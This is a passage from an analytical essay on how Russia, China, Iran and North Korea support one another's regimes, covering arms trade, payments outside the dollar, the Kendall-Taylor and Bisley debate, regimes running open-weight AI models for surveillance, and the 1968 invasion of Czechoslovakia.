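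Iran has already sold Russia its drone design and cannot sell it again. After Israeli strikes damaged Iran's drone factories in June 2025, Moscow reportedly refused to send it Russian-made Shaheds, according to *Iran, China, Russia, and North Korea Are Joining Forces Against America*, published by JINSA, an American institute that supports close ties with Israel. Russia did apparently send some during the 2026 war. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Iran armed Russia with Shaheds* that Iran wanted the Geran-5, a still faster Russian model. Iran was paid for its design and still exchanges engineers with Russia, but it now has to ask Russia for the improved version.

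### Money outside the dollar

The four governments also need to pay one another. A payment in dollars normally passes through an American bank, which Washington can order to block it. By late 2026 China and Russia were settling more than 95 per cent of their trade in yuan or roubles, up from about 25 per cent five years earlier, according to an *Economist* editorial that Infobae published in Spanish.

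Trading in yuan instead of dollars requires less trust between Russia and China than it might seem to, because their trade is nearly balanced. According to Chinese customs figures, it came to about 245 billion dollars in 2024, and Russia sold only slightly more than it bought, so it can spend most of the yuan it earns on Chinese goods. Russia's trade with India was much less balanced, and in 2023 Russia's foreign minister complained that the country had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use. Saving yuan does require trust, because China could freeze Russia's savings as Western governments froze its euros and dollars in 2022. Chinese banks also still fear American sanctions, even when they don't use the dollar.

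Smuggling works in a similar way, with traders taking a fee for each cargo. A "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade sanctions carries much of Iran's oil to China, and the *Economist* editorial says it has grown by 1,500 per cent since 2022. Sanctioned electronics can also arrive within a few months. Ukrainian intelligence found that Shaheds Russia fired at the end of March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025. By August its database listed 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons.

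Little of this directly protects a ruler from his own people. Bowman and colleagues argue that the four regimes also share surveillance and censorship technology, which helps them control their populations. Russia and China veto United Nations resolutions that would put pressure on their clients. Friendly governments send observers to approve one another's elections, as they did for Russia's in 2024 and Myanmar's in 2025 and 2026. Governments give up little by providing such help, and the recipient can see at once whether he has received it. It is hard to measure how much these favours prolong a regime, since most of the recipients had the police and the army on their side anyway.

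### Whether the exchange will last

Kendall-Taylor has made the best-known case that the group will endure. Kendall-Taylor and Lokker (2025) wrote *The Axis of Upheaval* just after Russia and China had done little to help Iran in the twelve-day war of June 2025. They accept that the four avoid unnecessary sacrifices for one another, but think this is normal and did not prevent earlier help. China gave Russia little more than diplomatic support in the first months after the invasion of Ukraine, and almost six months passed before reports of Iranian drones in Russia. Substantial help came later, when the partners had seen how the war was going.

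They also argue that the reasons for cooperating will remain after the war in Ukraine. Russia wants to push the United States out of Europe as well as control Ukraine. Competition with Washington gives China more reason each year to look for partners. Even a friendly American president will not make Putin abandon the others, because he cannot be sure what the next president will do. US European Command, the American military headquarters for Europe, paid for the report, which concentrates on threats the command would have to face. A year later Kendall-Taylor had not changed her mind. Raufoglu reports in *Russia's 'Axis Of Upheaval' Is Built To Last Beyond Ukraine* that she thinks people who judge the group as a traditional military alliance miss the bigger picture.

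The commitment problem also makes it harder for outsiders to break up the group of autocracies. The United States could do so only by offering one of the members something better, and that member would have to trust the offer to last. But every four years an election may replace the president who made it. Distrust between Russia and the democracies may therefore do more to hold the group together than any trust among its members.

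Nick Bisley, an Australian professor of international relations, is more sceptical. In the Lowy Institute's *The rise of authoritarian cooperation*, he describes the four as transactional, leaderless and divided by competing interests. Their leaders have never held a four-way summit. In 2026 the foreign ministers of BRICS, which includes Russia, China and Iran, could not agree on a joint statement about the war in Iran. Beijing thinks its system is better than liberal democracy but does not want to lead a worldwide movement. Bisley finds that these governments cooperate best when they resist a shared pressure and worst when several of them must coordinate policy for a common goal.

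The four states' interests do conflict. China wants cheap oil and a calm Middle East, while Russia gains from expensive oil and disorder. *The Economist* reports that China worries about Russia's influence in North Korea, though it responded by improving its own relations with Kim Jong Un and dropping its public objections to his nuclear programme. The four commonly spy on and steal from one another, and they often keep their best military technology to themselves. China has copied Russian fighters and air-defence missiles for decades. T2COM (2026), a US Army command, calls this copying an obstacle to closer cooperation but expects transfers to continue case by case, since neither country has many other suppliers.

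Kendall-Taylor and Bisley disagree less than their wording suggests. Bisley calls the cooperation real and routine and expects it to outlive the war in Ukraine. In the Lowy Institute podcast *Are we entering a new illiberal order?*, he discusses why such a messy coalition might be harder to counter than a formal alliance. Kendall-Taylor does not claim that the four would fight for each other. According to IBTimes UK's *The 'Axis of Aggressors'*, Bowman and colleagues also concede that the group's members do not fully trust one another and have no mutual defence pact, though they think the practical result is much the same. CSIS's *Adversaries and the Future of Competition* forecasts deeper ties between pairs of countries, the form most of the cooperation has taken so far.

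The main disagreement is over whether shallow cooperation is enough to matter, and that depends on what the cooperation is expected to do. Bisley asks whether the four could build a new international order, which would take leadership and common purpose that they lack. A ruler who wants to stay in office needs much less from them. Their ideological differences, which Bisley lists as a weakness, may even help. If Walt was right that movements with a single centre tend to split, then a theocracy, a Leninist party and a personalist ruler have an advantage over Mao and Khrushchev, because none of them can accuse another of betraying a shared doctrine.

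However, most accounts trace the cooperation to a common enemy. The Carnegie Endowment considers a perceived threat from the West the main cause, ahead of ideology and economic ties. If that is right, success would weaken the group, because autocracies that no longer feared the democracies would have less reason to supply one another and more reason to worry about the strongest among them.

### A regime that runs its own model

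The benefits of trade last only while the trade continues, but a regime can keep using an AI model it has already downloaded whatever anyone else later decides. An interior ministry that starts from public weights does not even need a patron.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed, so this is roughly the gap between open and closed models. In late 2025 Epoch had estimated that open models lagged by about three months, using the best open model from any country, so the gap depends somewhat on which models are compared. German Gref's figure of six months between China and the United States falls between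 the two estimates.

A seven-month lag matters a great deal to an air force whose rival has the newer model, but much less to a police ministry, because the people it watches are not building frontier AI. If a model can summarise intercepted messages well enough in 2026, it will do so equally well in 2036. Opponents can improve their methods, for example by using newer AI to write innocent-looking messages, but few of them will have more computing power than the state.

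The hardware for this is scarce, but the ministry doesn't need much of it. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the model with some memory left to run it. Delta Computers presented a Russian machine in 2025 that has up to 20 of these chips and could hold two copies.

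Suppose the ministry wants the model to read five million messages a day, each about 500 tokens long. That is 2.5 billion tokens a day, or about 29,000 a second. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip machines read about 73,700 tokens a second while serving customers, and that somewhat more than half of these were repeated text that the machine didn't have to process again. That leaves about 32,000 tokens of new text a second. At that speed, one machine could read all the messages and another could write the recommendations.

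Chips break, and a country under sanctions may not be able to replace them. If a tenth of the ministry's sixteen chips failed every year, sixteen spares would last about ten years. A government that can smuggle in thirty-two chips once has much less to fear from a supplier than one that needs a delivery every month. But training a competitive new model takes thousands of chips at least, and very few autocracies could do it without Chinese or smuggled hardware.

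Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in the world at running models quickly, and a ministry would get much less out of the same machines. It would also need people to connect the model to police records, adapt it to local languages, keep intruders out and notice when its advice is wrong. People with these skills can usually find work abroad. Maksut Shadaev, Russia's digital minister, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. A smaller autocracy might have to hire foreign contractors, and would then depend on a foreign company again.

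Ceaușescu's pursuit of self-reliance impoverished Romania through debt repayments, but two computers and a few dozen engineers would not do that to a country. A more serious weakness is that a model protects a regime against only some of the dangers it faces. It can help the police find organisers of protests, and perhaps plotters, but it can't feed the country or stop an invasion. The officials who run it can also turn it against the ruler.

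It is debatable whether this counts as collective entrenchment. A Chinese company that publishes a model helps dictators, democracies and dissidents, and it may only want customers. But ten regimes that had each secured themselves alone could last as long as ten that had done it together, with the same result for the people living under them.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Domination is the extreme case, because the patron relies on its army instead of trust. In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party. His government ended censorship and promised reforms, while insisting that the country would stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet leaders feared that the party would lose control and that the reforms would spread.

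The Soviet leaders sought promises from Dubček before they used force. At talks in the border town of Čierna nad Tisou at the end of July 1968, they understood that he had agreed to rein in the press and remove certain officials. On 13 August Brezhnev telephoned him to complain that he had not done so. Hardliners in the Czechoslovak leadership, including Vasil Biľak, had meanwhile secretly written to the Soviet Union asking it to intervene. On the night of 20 August, troops from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria invaded. The Czechoslovak army did not fight, but the invaders killed more than a hundred civilians in the following months.

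After the invasion, the hardliners could not at first find enough support to form a new government. The Soviets took Dubček to Moscow, made him sign an agreement that reversed most of his reforms, and sent him back to office. Gustáv Husák replaced him in April 1969 and expelled more than 300,000 members from the party. The regime lasted twenty-one years after the invasion, until the Soviet Union was no longer willing to use force to defend it.

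Invading Czechoslovakia gave Moscow the assurance that Dubček's promises had not, but it frightened other communist governments. Romania refused to take part and condemned the invasion, and Albania left the Warsaw Pact. Chinese leaders feared that Brezhnev's claim to defend socialism everywhere might apply to them, and many historians think this fear contributed to China's ambush of Soviet troops on Zhenbao Island the following March. A patron that keeps one client in power by force gives its other partners a reason to keep their distance. The method also works only where the patron's army can go, and neither Russia nor China could have used it in Iran in 2026.

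### What trade and copying cannot supply

| Kind of help | Does it work without trust? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, oil and parts for payment | Yes | Either side can stop after one bad delivery |
| A weapon design or licence | Yes, if the buyer pays first | The seller loses its hold once the buyer has learned to make it |
| Vetoes and friendly election observers | Yes | They cost little and the recipient sees them at once |
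| Published AI models and copied laws | Yes | The user keeps them whatever the source does |
| Rescue in war | Rarely | It becomes most expensive when the client needs it |
| Joint command | No | One government has to put its soldiers under another |
| Shared control of critical systems | No | A betrayal could bring down the regime |

A ruler who needs rescuing needs all the help within the same week, so he and his ally cannot exchange it for something else in stages. Iran faced this problem in 2025 and again in 2026, when it received somewhat more help. North Korea's deployment of soldiers to Kursk was closer to ordinary trade, since Kim could have stopped sending men if Russia had stopped paying. Outsiders also doubt that China would honour its defence treaty with North Korea.

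Armies can train together for years without being able to fight as one. Bisley's example is the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led group of former Soviet states that has held exercises every year for more than two decades and still has no meaningful joint capability. The four autocracies have no common command. NATO has one, and its members accept that an American general always holds the top post. To form one, China and Russia would each have to let the other's generals direct its forces. Khrushchev told Mao in 1958 that nobody could fight a war under two commanders.

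Shared control of critical systems is harder still, since it would have to work in peacetime as well. *The Economist* expects Russia, Iran and North Korea to depend increasingly on China's AI infrastructure for cyberattacks, disinformation and developing autonomous weapons. They would be renting access to systems that China controls, which distrustful governments may accept for work they could do without, such as writing propaganda. But if a regime uses Chinese computers to store the names of officers it suspects of plotting against it, China will know which officers to contact when it wants a different ruler.
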